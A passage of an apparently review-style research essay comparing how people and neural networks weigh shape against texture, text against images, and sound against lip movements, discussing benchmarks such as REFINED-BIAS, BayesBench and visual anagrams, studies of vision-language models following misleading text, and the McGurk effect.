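- the image cut into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled, to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear;
- the image smoothed by a filter that removes fine detail but keeps strong edges, to weaken texture;
- the image in shades of grey.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of a given photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They answered by clicking on written category names, so the icons could not influence them. For each observer, Burgert and colleagues divided the accuracy on altered images by the accuracy on the originals:

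| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
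| Swin (vision transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with weakened texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept with disrupted local shape. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people on every measure except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. Architecture alone didn't determine the result, since the plain vision transformer had nearly the same profile as the ResNet-50 with modern training.

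The same table also supports part of the older claim. Weakening texture reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth, so the network depended on texture far more than people did.

Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of an 8 by 8 shuffle onto unshuffled images. The standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on these images and 7% on the shuffled ones, while ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35%. The edges therefore account for only part of the loss, though a large part in the older network. Some of the apparent improvement in using shape may come from networks getting better at ignoring these edges.

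The alterations also don't remove equal amounts of information. Burgert and colleagues found that the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of an image's edge structure, while the smoothing filter left about half of its fine detail. An observer who used shape and texture equally would therefore seem to rely more on shape.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this objection and tries to correct for it. The researchers measured how well the categories could still be told apart after each alteration, then compared alterations that reduced this by about the same amount. In these comparisons, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy when blur weakened texture than when a grid distortion weakened shape, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

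The reversal isn't decisive either, because blur softens outlines as well as texture. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a similar blur removed about a third of the edge structure. Whether a network appears to rely more on shape or texture therefore depends on how the experimenter removes each cue. Comparisons between people and networks are safer, because both saw the same altered images.

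The cues a network relies on also depend on what it has to recognize. Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and found that it relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls. They then trained the same architecture from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite images. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy without colour, which matters in diagnosing skin and tissue samples. The satellite networks depended heavily on texture, probably because farmland and housing have characteristic patterns but no characteristic outline. Even a learner that finds the natural categories in its data may therefore use different cues from one domain to the next.

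### Showing one cue alone

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* introduces a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS, which tests whether a network can use shape or texture when the other is absent. The researchers chose ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. They collected 300 photographs per category. To make a shape image, they cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut small patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained.

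Sixty-six people judged the new images, and another 22 judged the older stylised ones. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement; it is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. For texture, kappa was 0.80 on the new images and 0.29 on the old ones. For shape, it was 0.98 on the new images and 0.73 on the old ones. People also identified the new textures correctly 87% of the time, about twice as often as the old ones.

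The benchmark scores each cue separately, using the network's ranking of all the labels. If the correct label for image $i$ comes in position $r_i$, the score over $N$ images is

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct first choice earns 1, a correct label in second place earns 0.5, and one in hundredth place earns 0.01. The score therefore gives credit for near misses and can't rise just because a network gets worse at the other cue. It changes how several kinds of training look:

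| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on stylised images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| One modern training recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Resistance to strong attacks | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The network trained to resist attacks seems the most human on the stylised images, but on the new images it is worse than the standard network at recognizing both shape and texture. The modern recipe made a network much better at recognizing shape, but this did not show up in the older score because the network had also improved at texture.

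The new benchmark also changed a conclusion about how shape preference relates to accuracy. On the stylised images, a stronger preference for shape was associated with higher ImageNet accuracy when researchers varied the architecture, but with lower accuracy when they varied the training. On the new images, a stronger shape preference was associated with higher accuracy in both cases.

The standard ResNet-50's sensitivities to shape and texture are almost equal. This is weaker evidence against a texture preference than the researchers claim, because no image in the benchmark has a shape and a texture that indicate different categories. The shape images and texture images also show different categories, so the comparison partly measures whether clocks, for example, are easier to recognize than strawberries.

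The results depend heavily on the choice of categories. The researchers had judged the benchmark partly by whether training methods meant to encourage shape produced the expected rise in the relative score for shape. With less distinctive categories, none of those methods had a statistically significant effect. REFINED-BIAS is therefore better evidence about how well networks can use each cue than about which cue they prefer.

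### The same parts in two arrangements

A network can recognize contours without taking in the whole shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator made each pair by removing noise in small steps. At every step for this pair, it calculated how to make one arrangement look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant, and then combined the two changes.

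The test has 72 pairs of images covering nine animal categories. The two images in each pair show different animals made from the same pieces, arranged differently. A model passes a pair only if it names both animals, so guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. A model that ignores the arrangement can't pass, because it would give the same answer for both images.

| Model | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
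| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (trained on images and text) | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (trained on images and text) | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (trained on images without labels) | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (trained on category labels) | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 (trained on category labels) | 16.7% |
| BagNets (limited to small patches) | 1.4% to 5.6% |

The best of the 86 models came close to people's performance. The BagNets failed, which suggests that a model can't pass by looking only at the seams between pieces. SigLIP and the label-trained transformer have similar designs and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but one passed more than three times as many pairs as the other. Comparing their ImageNet accuracy alone would have missed this large difference in how they recognize objects.

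Training on repainted images, training against attacks and keeping only a layer's most active units all raised the shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. *The Shape of Events* reports a similar result from a removal test. Shuffling or rotating patches of an image reduced accuracy in much the same way for a network trained on repainted photographs as for an ordinary one. Training a network to ignore texture therefore doesn't necessarily teach it to use whole shapes.

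Doshi and colleagues also whitened the backgrounds of the original conflict images, as Tartaglini and colleagues had done, and the shape bias rose across the 86 models. The increase was about as large as the one from training on repainted images, even though only the test images had changed.

The anagram result is more encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis than the repainted images were. Researchers repainted photographs specifically to make networks use shape, whereas SigLIP and DINOv2 learned to use the arrangement of parts from two different, more general kinds of training. Wentworth predicts this sort of convergence. However, both models learned from photographs that people had taken, and the test covers only nine kinds of animal.

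### Reliance and preference

Removing a cue shows how much an observer depends on it, whereas a cue conflict shows which cue the observer follows when both are available. This difference weakens Burgert and colleagues' claim that their result refutes the texture bias.

Suppose three observers recognize shape and texture independently and answer wrongly only when they recognize neither. The first two recognize each cue in 90% of images, but the first goes by shape whenever it can and the second goes by texture whenever it can. The third also goes by texture whenever it can, but it recognizes texture in 75% of images and shape in only 30%.

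| Observer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy kept without texture | Accuracy kept without shape | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape first | 99% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Texture first | 99% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Texture first, poor at shape | 82.5% | 36% | 91% | 9% |

The first two observers give opposite answers to most conflict images, but a removal experiment can't distinguish them. Losing texture would hardly affect one of the last two observers and would severely impair the other, a difference that a conflict experiment can't detect. A standard ResNet-50 can therefore follow texture in most conflicts and still keep 80% of its accuracy when texture is weak, so Burgert and colleagues' result is compatible with the original one.

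The first two observers look alike under removal because their cues are redundant. Redundancy is one of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a concept that different minds can translate, so for the concepts that best fit the hypothesis, removal experiments will tend to show little reliance on any single cue. Cue-conflict experiments can still reveal a difference between the observers in those cases. The better design depends on which failure is the concern. When a household robot meets a hairless cat, the usual texture cue is missing, so the owner should care how well the robot recognizes outlines alone. If the cat is wearing a tiger costume, the robot's preference between shape and texture matters more because the two cues conflict.

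### What remains of the texture claim

Standard ImageNet networks follow texture much more often than people do on the stylised images. This finding holds with the full list of labels, and Tartaglini and colleagues found an even stronger texture preference using the networks' internal responses. But it doesn't establish a general preference for texture over shape, because whitening the background alone made ResNet-50 slightly favour shape.

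The older networks' weakness may be better described as a failure to use the arrangement of parts. ResNet-50 can recognize objects from contours alone, but it passed only a sixth of the anagram pairs. Much of what the original experiment counted as texture may have been local shape, such as the outline of a cat's ear. A network that recognizes a cat this way still differs from one that uses the shape of the whole animal.

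Not all neural networks have this weakness, since CLIP came close to people in the removal experiment and SigLIP did so on the anagrams. Both models turn images into internal codes. A general-purpose assistant adds a language model, which may or may not use the information in those codes. None of the removal, isolation or anagram studies tested such an assistant, so they don't show whether its answers would still reflect a human-like use of shape.

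## Text and image in conflict in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in both text and pictures, so an experimenter can give it a passage that contradicts a picture. A photograph might show a blue sky while the passage describes a grey one, and the experimenter records which colour the model names. Similar conflicts arise in ordinary use, for instance when a search tool returns a passage about the wrong object.

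### The claim of blind faith in text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For all but the web pages, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one passage that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. Deng and colleagues kept the questions on which a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone. They calculated text preference as the share of text answers among answers that matched either source. This is the same kind of ratio as the shape bias.

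With misleading passages about photographs, the text preference was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 83% for Claude Haiku, 29% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%, while Claude Sonnet's hardly changed. Deng and colleagues called the pattern "blind faith in text", which fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Claude Haiku much better than the other three models.

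Even the models that relied heavily on text tended to follow the image when they had high confidence in the image's answer and low confidence in the text's. Telling a model to focus on the image made little difference, but the order of the inputs mattered. One model, Phi-3.5, followed the text more when it came before the image. The effect of order is hard to isolate, however. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points out that an earlier comparison moved the instructions and warnings along with the text, so its result could reflect the position of the text or of the instructions and warnings.

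A high text preference can also arise without bias. The passage states its answer outright, whereas the model has to work out the image's answer from pixels, so even an unbiased observer would often follow the text, just as a person in fog would believe a road sign over a glimpse of the road. To show a bias, the experimenter has to know how strong the evidence from each source was for that model.

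### Separating the evidence from its weight

Barua and colleagues measured the two separately. They used 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers. Of these, 1,000 were about scanned documents and 1,000 about photographs, with passages from Deng and colleagues. The other 765 were about real-world scenes, with passages by Gemini 3 Flash. Every question came in 36 versions, which combined six levels of image blur with six levels of damage to the text, from no damage to the replacement of every word. They tested four small open models and no people.

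For each version, they measured how strongly the model preferred the text's answer to the image's answer, in log-odds, under four conditions: with the question alone, with the text, with the image, and with both. The preference with the question alone is the prior, $\pi_0$. Subtracting it from the preferences with one source gives the evidence from the text, $e_T$, and from the image, $e_V$. They then predicted the preference with both sources, $s$, from

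$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

where $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the two fitted weights. Positive values favour the text's answer, so $e_T$ is usually positive and $e_V$ usually negative. An ideal observer would have both weights equal to 1.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights only on versions in which at most one source was damaged, and tested the equation on new questions in which both were. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the models' preferences that each rule accounted for:

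| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stronger source only | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Same, plus an interaction between text and image | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The rule that follows only the stronger source did worst, so the weaker source must have influenced the preferences too. The interaction term, which lets the influence of the text depend on what the image supports, improved the fit by at most 0.001. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which can capture almost any pattern, improved it by at most 0.015. This is good evidence that the models' preferences are close to a weighted sum.

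The weights also predicted preferences when the text and images were degraded in other ways. Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring the image, and rewrote each passage so that it stayed fluent but gave less and less support for its answer. One series of rewrites began with skis that had "Rossignol" clearly visible on the side and ended with a skier and no mention of a brand. Weights fitted on blur and replaced words predicted preferences on the new versions almost as well as weights fitted to those versions, with $R^2$ never more than 0.021 lower. The weights seem to describe how a model treats text and images for a given kind of question, rather than how it reacts to blur in particular.

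This way of measuring preferences can mislead because it compares two answers that the experimenter supplies, even if the model would never write either. Gemma3-4B at first gave the two answers a combined probability of about 3 in 100 million, partly because it tended to begin its reply with a capital letter. Starting its reply with "The answer is" raised that probability to about 0.6, but the equation still fitted Gemma3 less well than it fitted the other models.

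### How a model can favour the image and still follow the text

Qwen3.5-4B gave the image more weight than the text on all three kinds of question. Its image weights were between 0.71 and 0.82, and its text weights between 0.43 and 0.54. Applying these weights to the model's average evidence on undamaged inputs gives the following:

| Questions about | Text evidence | Image evidence | Text after weighting | Image after weighting | Prior | Total |
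|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 4.36 | −3.03 | 2.36 | −2.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Photographs | 6.13 | −3.01 | 2.61 | −2.28 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.77 | −1.65 | 2.27 | −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

On real-world scenes, the text supplied almost three times as much evidence as the image. The model weighted the image more heavily, which reduced the text's lead to about two to one. The total of 1.00 means that the model still favoured the text's answer, by odds of about 2.7 to 1. A researcher who counted only answers would therefore wrongly conclude that the model is biased towards text.

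For every model and kind of question, the undamaged text supplied between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much evidence as the undamaged image. Barua and colleagues conclude that much of the "blind faith in text" comes from this difference. Their argument is persuasive because about two thirds of their passages come from Deng and colleagues. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B also had a real bias toward text, giving it 1.45 times the weight of the image on photographs. The 7B version weighted the two equally.

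Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, used much the same equation on 2,000 questions about photographs, each paired with a document that named a wrong but similar object, colour or position. They also found that some models gave the text more weight than the image and others gave it less. The text's weight was 1.32 and 1.23 times the image's in two LLaVA models, 0.94 times in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.68 times in InternVL3-8B. The older LLaVA family, which had some of the highest scores in Deng and colleagues' study, therefore seems to favour text more than the evidence justifies.

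Basavaraj and Chandel's weights were all below 1, as were Barua and colleagues'. Random error in the single-source measurements may explain part of this, because it makes fitted weights too small. But Basavaraj and Chandel corrected for that error by asking each question with the two answers in both orders, and their weights stayed between 0.59 and 0.90. The models seem to give each source somewhat less weight when the other is present.

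A model may give the text's answer because it already favors that answer. To check for this, Basavaraj and Chandel paired their questions. In one pair, one image showed a bus while the document said truck, and the other showed a truck while the document said bus. A model that says "bus" both times is following neither source consistently. This happened in 28% to 41% of pairs. For LLaVA-1.6, it was as common as following the text both times, so a test with only one question from each pair would have greatly overstated how consistently the model follows text. Barua and colleagues' equation handles the same problem through the prior.

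### Estimating a quantity from two sources

Categories such as "bus" and "truck" have no midpoint, so these experiments can't show whether a model averages two estimates. BayesBench, by Ma and colleagues, has four tasks with numerical answers: locate a mark on a line, give the ratio of two line lengths, estimate the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and estimate how long a conversation lasted from its transcript. The first three have both image and text versions. For example, the text version of a line is typed out in characters, with a "0" for the mark.

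Ma and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. They also collected human answers through a website but did not report how many people took part. The participants saw only two of the experimental variations. Ma and colleagues used the human answers as a reference for overall error and for signs of reliance on a prior, but not to compare how people and models combine text with images. The best models had errors as low as people's or lower.

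Each model saw its own earlier trials and answers as it went along, so it could learn what range of values to expect. An observer with noisy information should then shift its answers towards the middle of that range. If $x$ is the true value and $\mu_p$ is the value the observer expects beforehand, the average answer is

$$\hat{s}=w_p\,\mu_p+(1-w_p)\,x$$

The weight $w_p$ should rise when the input gets noisier or the expectation gets firmer. Ma and colleagues tested five such changes: they blurred the image by a constant amount, blurred it by an increasing amount, lengthened the history of earlier trials, gave the model the range of earlier values, or told it that the data were noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer. The Bayesian Consistency Score adds 1 for each change that raises $w_p$ or leaves it the same, and subtracts 1 for each change that lowers it. A change scores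 0 if $w_p$ ends above 0.9, since the model is then almost ignoring the stimulus. With five changes on each of three tasks, the score ranges from −15 to 15.

GPT-5 Mini had the highest total score across the three tasks, 11.9, followed by Llama-4 Maverick with 10.9, GPT-4o with 6.8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 6.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 0.7. These totals need some caution because an unchanged weight counts as a success, so a model that never relied on a prior could in principle get full marks. Also, one of the five changes more or less amounts to telling the model what to do.

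GPT-5 Mini's result on the winding path shows how little the score reveals about combining sources. The text version described the path in full, and GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 of the error made by always guessing the middle of the range. With the image alone, its error was 0.2. If these errors are random and independent, the image deserves a weight of

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.0025$$

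or a quarter of one per cent. A model in this position should ignore the picture. Yet when GPT-5 Mini had both versions, the image still pulled its answers away from the correct ones. Even a small excess is costly here. An image weight of 10% would more than double the error, from 0.01 to about 0.022. So the model with the best accuracy and the best consistency score failed at the simplest case of cue combination, in which one source is almost perfect.

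Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, had a lower error than the best weighted average of its own text and image answers. That average is a limit only for observers who form two separate estimates and then average them. A model that processes both inputs together can use details of one to interpret the other, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they take the result as a sign that the model combines the sources more efficiently than some biological systems, including humans.

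### An average that hides copying

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, looked more closely at individual answers. Their task resembles the mark-on-a-line task from BayesBench, but they varied the reliability of the text as well as the image. The image showed a red blob on a ruler from 0 to 1, and the blob varied over six levels from small and sharp to wide and noisy. A sentence gave the position either exactly or as an interval, such as "between 0.45 and 0.75", with six levels of precision. On conflict trials, the blob and the middle of the interval were 0.05 or 0.10 apart. Xie and Alanwar ran six open models on all 36 combinations, with 250 trials of each, and tested no people.

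They used each model's errors with a single source to calculate the ideal weight of the image in each combination, then plotted the model's actual weight against it. A slope of 1 means that the model's weight changes as much as it should when reliability changes, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't change.

| Model | Slope |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 |
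| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 |

All the slopes are positive, so every model adjusted in the right direction, though most adjusted far too little. The exact figures depend on how the ideal observer interprets the sentence. In the table, the observer treats every value in the interval as equally likely, which matches the sentence's wording. If the observer instead assumes a normal distribution centered on the middle of the interval, the slopes are higher and two reach 0.99.

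But between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the middle of the interval. The models were often giving a number calculated from the text, with no visible influence from the image. Using only the text is sensible when the sentence gives an exact value, but it did so at only one level in six. When the sentence gives a range of 0.45 to 0.75 and the image shows a sharp blob at 0.50, the two sources are consistent and the best answer is about 0.50, but a model using only the text would answer 0.60.

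A fitted weight can't show whether a model blends the text and image or switches between them, because both can give the same average answer. A model that only switches could even have a slope of 1, as long as it copies the text less often when the sentence is vaguer.

Switching at random between text and image is less precise than averaging them, so the variance test that Alais and Burr used on people would distinguish the two strategies. A plot of the individual answers would too, with one peak for averaging and two for switching. Llama-4 Maverick's low error in BayesBench is hard to explain by switching, unless the model could tell on each trial which source was better. For the other models in BayesBench, either strategy could have produced the average weight.

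In some of Xie and Alanwar's results, models gave text too little weight. With a sharp blob and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, although the sentence was the better source. When they removed the ruler, leaving the models to judge position on a bare canvas, five of the six gave the image a weight of 0.07 or less, where the ideal was up to 0.20. Errors in both directions suggest that the models rely more on a rough rule about which source is usable than on a calculation of how reliable each one is.

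### Why one study finds blending and another finds copying

Barua and colleagues' models behaved as if they added up evidence from both sources, while Xie and Alanwar's often repeated the answer from one source. Some of this difference comes from what the researchers recorded. Barua and colleagues recorded log-odds, which are graded. If a sharper image lowers a model's log-odds for "grey" over "blue" from 3 to 1, the image has had an effect, even though "grey" is still the most likely answer. Xie and Alanwar recorded only the answers, with the temperature at 0 so that the model always chose its most likely next word. Their data therefore didn't show any influence too weak to change the answer.

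The two measurements often disagree. When Barua and colleagues had their models reason about the question before choosing an answer, the choice matched the log-odds in 75% to 82% of the cases in which the model was consistent. Where the preference was weakest, the match was only 63% to 69%. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) reports 75% agreement in a similar comparison.

The type of conflict also affects whether a test can detect copying. There is no compromise between "blue" and "grey", so a model that weighs both sources and a model that copies one will both name a colour from one source. A compromise is usually possible on the ruler, so the two kinds of model can be told apart.

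The same process could produce both results. Suppose the sentence "between 0.45 and 0.75" alone makes a model a thousand times more likely to say 0.60 than 0.50, because 0.60 is the midpoint and so the obvious number to calculate. Suppose also that a blurred image favours 0.50 by ten to one. If the model adds the evidence in the way Barua and colleagues describe, 0.60 is still ahead by a hundred to one, and the model copies the text. On this account, it combines the sources correctly but treats a vague sentence as a precise one. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would only require reading the probabilities a model gives to each position on the ruler.

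People might also copy the text. If asked to combine a blurry picture with "between 0.45 and 0.75", many would probably give the midpoint, 0.60, to save effort. Ernst and Banks's participants saw and felt a ridge but weren't given a number, so their results don't show whether people would copy one. Copying departs from the ideal observer, but we can't treat it as a difference between models and people until someone gives people the ruler task.

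### Tests of newer models

Most of these models are small open ones with fewer than ten billion parameters, partly because measuring log-odds requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. The larger commercial models in BayesBench date from 2024 and 2025.

In the most recent test, Basavaraj and Chandel gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 500 of their questions. Its accuracy was 96.8% with a correct document and 60.2% with a false one. It repeated the false text in 33.8% of its answers. Many of the questions asked what the image showed, so this was plainly a mistake rather than a reasonable choice between two sources. The model switched to the false claim on 34.1% of the questions it had answered correctly with a correct document. InternVL3-8B, a much smaller open model that they ran in a compressed form, did so on 34.8%. On this evidence, following misleading text is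 not limited to old or small models.

Ghosh and colleagues tested how models respond to conflicts between text and an image when one of them becomes harder to read. In one set of conflicts, the image contained one written arithmetic problem and the text contained another. In a second set, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question. With arithmetic, five of six small open models shifted more when the text was damaged than when the image was. With charts, all six shifted more when the image was damaged. This reversal remained after the researchers allowed for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy. Two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same pattern with charts, and GPT-5.6-Luna also showed it with arithmetic. The weight a model gives to text therefore depends on the task, which is consistent with Barua and colleagues having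 to fit separate weights for each kind of question.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six models one instruction as text and a contradictory one inside an image. Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as likely to follow the text as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 was 300 times as likely. Every model nearly always obeyed either instruction on its own, so these differences reflect a preference rather than a failure to read the image. But they are a poor guide to how models weigh conflicting evidence, because a model may have good reason to distrust instructions in images.

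The ruler task needs only a model's answers, so anyone could run it on the largest current models through their ordinary interfaces, but no such results seem to be public.

### When the image contradicts what the model knows

An image can also conflict with what a model already knows. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs to make purple bananas and green stop signs, and marked each object with a box. They asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or the same question with "object" in place of "banana". The word "banana" adds no information about the picture, so any difference between the answers comes from what the model associates with the word.

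The same six models named the colour in the picture in 64% to 79% of cases when the colours were strong. Naming the object had a small effect, lowering the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. For things with no usual colour, such as cars and umbrellas, naming the object either had no effect or raised the probability slightly. When Xie and Alanwar desaturated the photographs, naming the object had a larger relative effect in five of the six models, as one would expect from an observer that relies more on prior knowledge when the evidence is weak.

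The comparison probably understates the influence of knowledge, since a purple banana still looks like a banana when the question calls it an "object". Xie and Alanwar also tried to calculate what an ideal observer would answer, but they dropped the calculation because it failed on objects with no usual colour, where it should have been easy. The experiment shows the direction of the effect but not whether its size is right.

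### Robots that ignore their instructions

Xie and Alanwar's last experiments concern robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used a simulator called LIBERO, which has several sets of tasks. In one set, the same scene allows ten different tasks, so a robot has to read the instruction to know what to do. In another, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a robot can identify the task from the scene alone.

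Xie and Alanwar kept the scene the same but replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there. In scenes where training had made instructions necessary, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials. In scenes that had always been enough to identify the task during training, it did so in at most 1% of trials and carried out the usual task instead. It performed the usual task just as well when the instruction was gibberish. A single version trained on all the sets also followed new instructions in the first kind of scene but not the second.

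This is the same redundancy problem as with the cat outlines and cat fur, except that one of the cues is now an instruction. In ordinary tests, the policy appears to understand the instruction even in scenes where it isn't using the words. An ideal observer with two redundant cues would keep using both in case one failed.

Redundancy had a less complete effect on a second policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, which also obeyed 97% of swapped instructions where they were necessary. Where they were redundant, it obeyed 28%, carried out the scene's usual task in 30% of trials and completed neither task in the other 42%. It was still somewhat sensitive to the instruction, but not enough to follow it reliably.

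Xie and Alanwar tested whether redundancy alone decides which cue a policy uses. If it does, adding a redundant visual cue should weaken the policy's use of instructions. They trained two policies in scenes where the instruction had been the only cue to the task. For one policy, they painted a small square in a corner of every training image, in a colour that identified the task. That policy still obeyed 92% of swapped instructions, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the instructions were unreadable, it carried out the task indicated by the square only 7% to 8% of the time, so it had hardly learned to use the squares.

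Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the policy had already learned to read instructions in earlier training, and these were enough to fit the data, so it had little to gain from learning to use the squares. The square covered only a sixty-fourth of the image and the training was fairly short, so a larger cue or longer training might have had more effect. If the explanation is right, it complicates the case for convergence, because two learners could finish training on the same data and still rely on different cues if each had learned a different one first.

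## Ambiguous speech and images shown to both people and models

Most experiments that set text against images had no human participants. Speech allows a closer comparison between people and models, because psychologists have played people clips of mismatched voices and faces since the 1970s, and researchers can now play the same clips to lip-reading networks. Researchers have also given people and models the same, or nearly the same, sounds and pictures that lie between two categories.

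### The McGurk effect

In 1976, Harry McGurk and John MacDonald described an illusion in which viewers watch a face say "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba". Many hear "da". The usual explanation is that "da" fits both cues fairly well, since it sounds similar to "ba" and speakers say it with an open mouth, as they do "ga".

Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, tested the illusion on 44 native Spanish speakers and on AV-HuBERT, a network that recognizes speech from sound and a video of the lips. Each person saw only one of 25 conflict clips, chosen at random, so nobody could learn to expect the mismatch. The network processed all 25 clips.

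| Answer | People | AV-HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| "da" (fused) | 21 (47.7%) | 17 (68%) |
| "ba" (heard) | 14 (31.8%) | 8 (32%) |
| "ga" (seen) | 6 (13.6%) | 0 |
| "pa" | 3 (6.8%) | 0 |

When the sound and the lip movements were both "ba", the network answered "ba" on 24 of 25 clips, so its "da" answers came from the conflict between the two.

Portillo López calls the matching rates of "ba" answers a "striking quantitative isomorphism" and suggests that the network has captured how strongly people resist the influence of lip movements on what they hear. The samples are too small to support that conclusion. With 8 "ba" answers out of 25, the network's true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 52%, and with 14 out of 44, the human rate could be between 20% and 47%. The true rates could therefore differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

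The same problem affects the claim that the network fuses too often. The standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the variation expected from chance:

$$z=\frac{0.680-0.477}{\sqrt{0.551\times0.449\times\left(\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{44}\right)}}\approx1.6$$

where 0.551 is the share of fused answers in both groups together. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten.

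Nine people answered "ga" or "pa", but the network never did. This is the clearest difference in the table, and it would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.02). Portillo López attributes it to noise in human perception that a rigid network lacks. But each person answered only once, so the data don't show whether individuals vary from moment to moment or consistently differ from one another.

### The same rate from different answers

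A larger study of the same network did not find this rigidity. In *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used clips of eight talkers that 100 people had judged in their own words in an earlier experiment. They made 100 variants of AV-HuBERT by adding small random changes to the layers that combine sound with lip movements.

| First sound of the answer | People | AV-HuBERT variants |
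|---|---|---|
| "b", as heard | 44% | 41% |
| Fused, such as "d" or "th" | 41% | 21% |
| No consonant, such as "ah" | 3% | 30% |
| "g", as seen | 6% | 0.3% |
| "f" | 2% | 6% |

Seeing the lips changed the answer about equally often for people (56%) and the variants (59%), but the new answers were quite different. About 30% of the variants' answers would have to move to another row to match the human ones. When the variants saw "ga" without sound, 58% of their answers had no consonant, so "ah" is probably the network's answer when it follows the lips. People mostly compromised, while the network seems to have followed the lips more often than it compromised. Recording only whether the answer was "ba" would have missed this difference.

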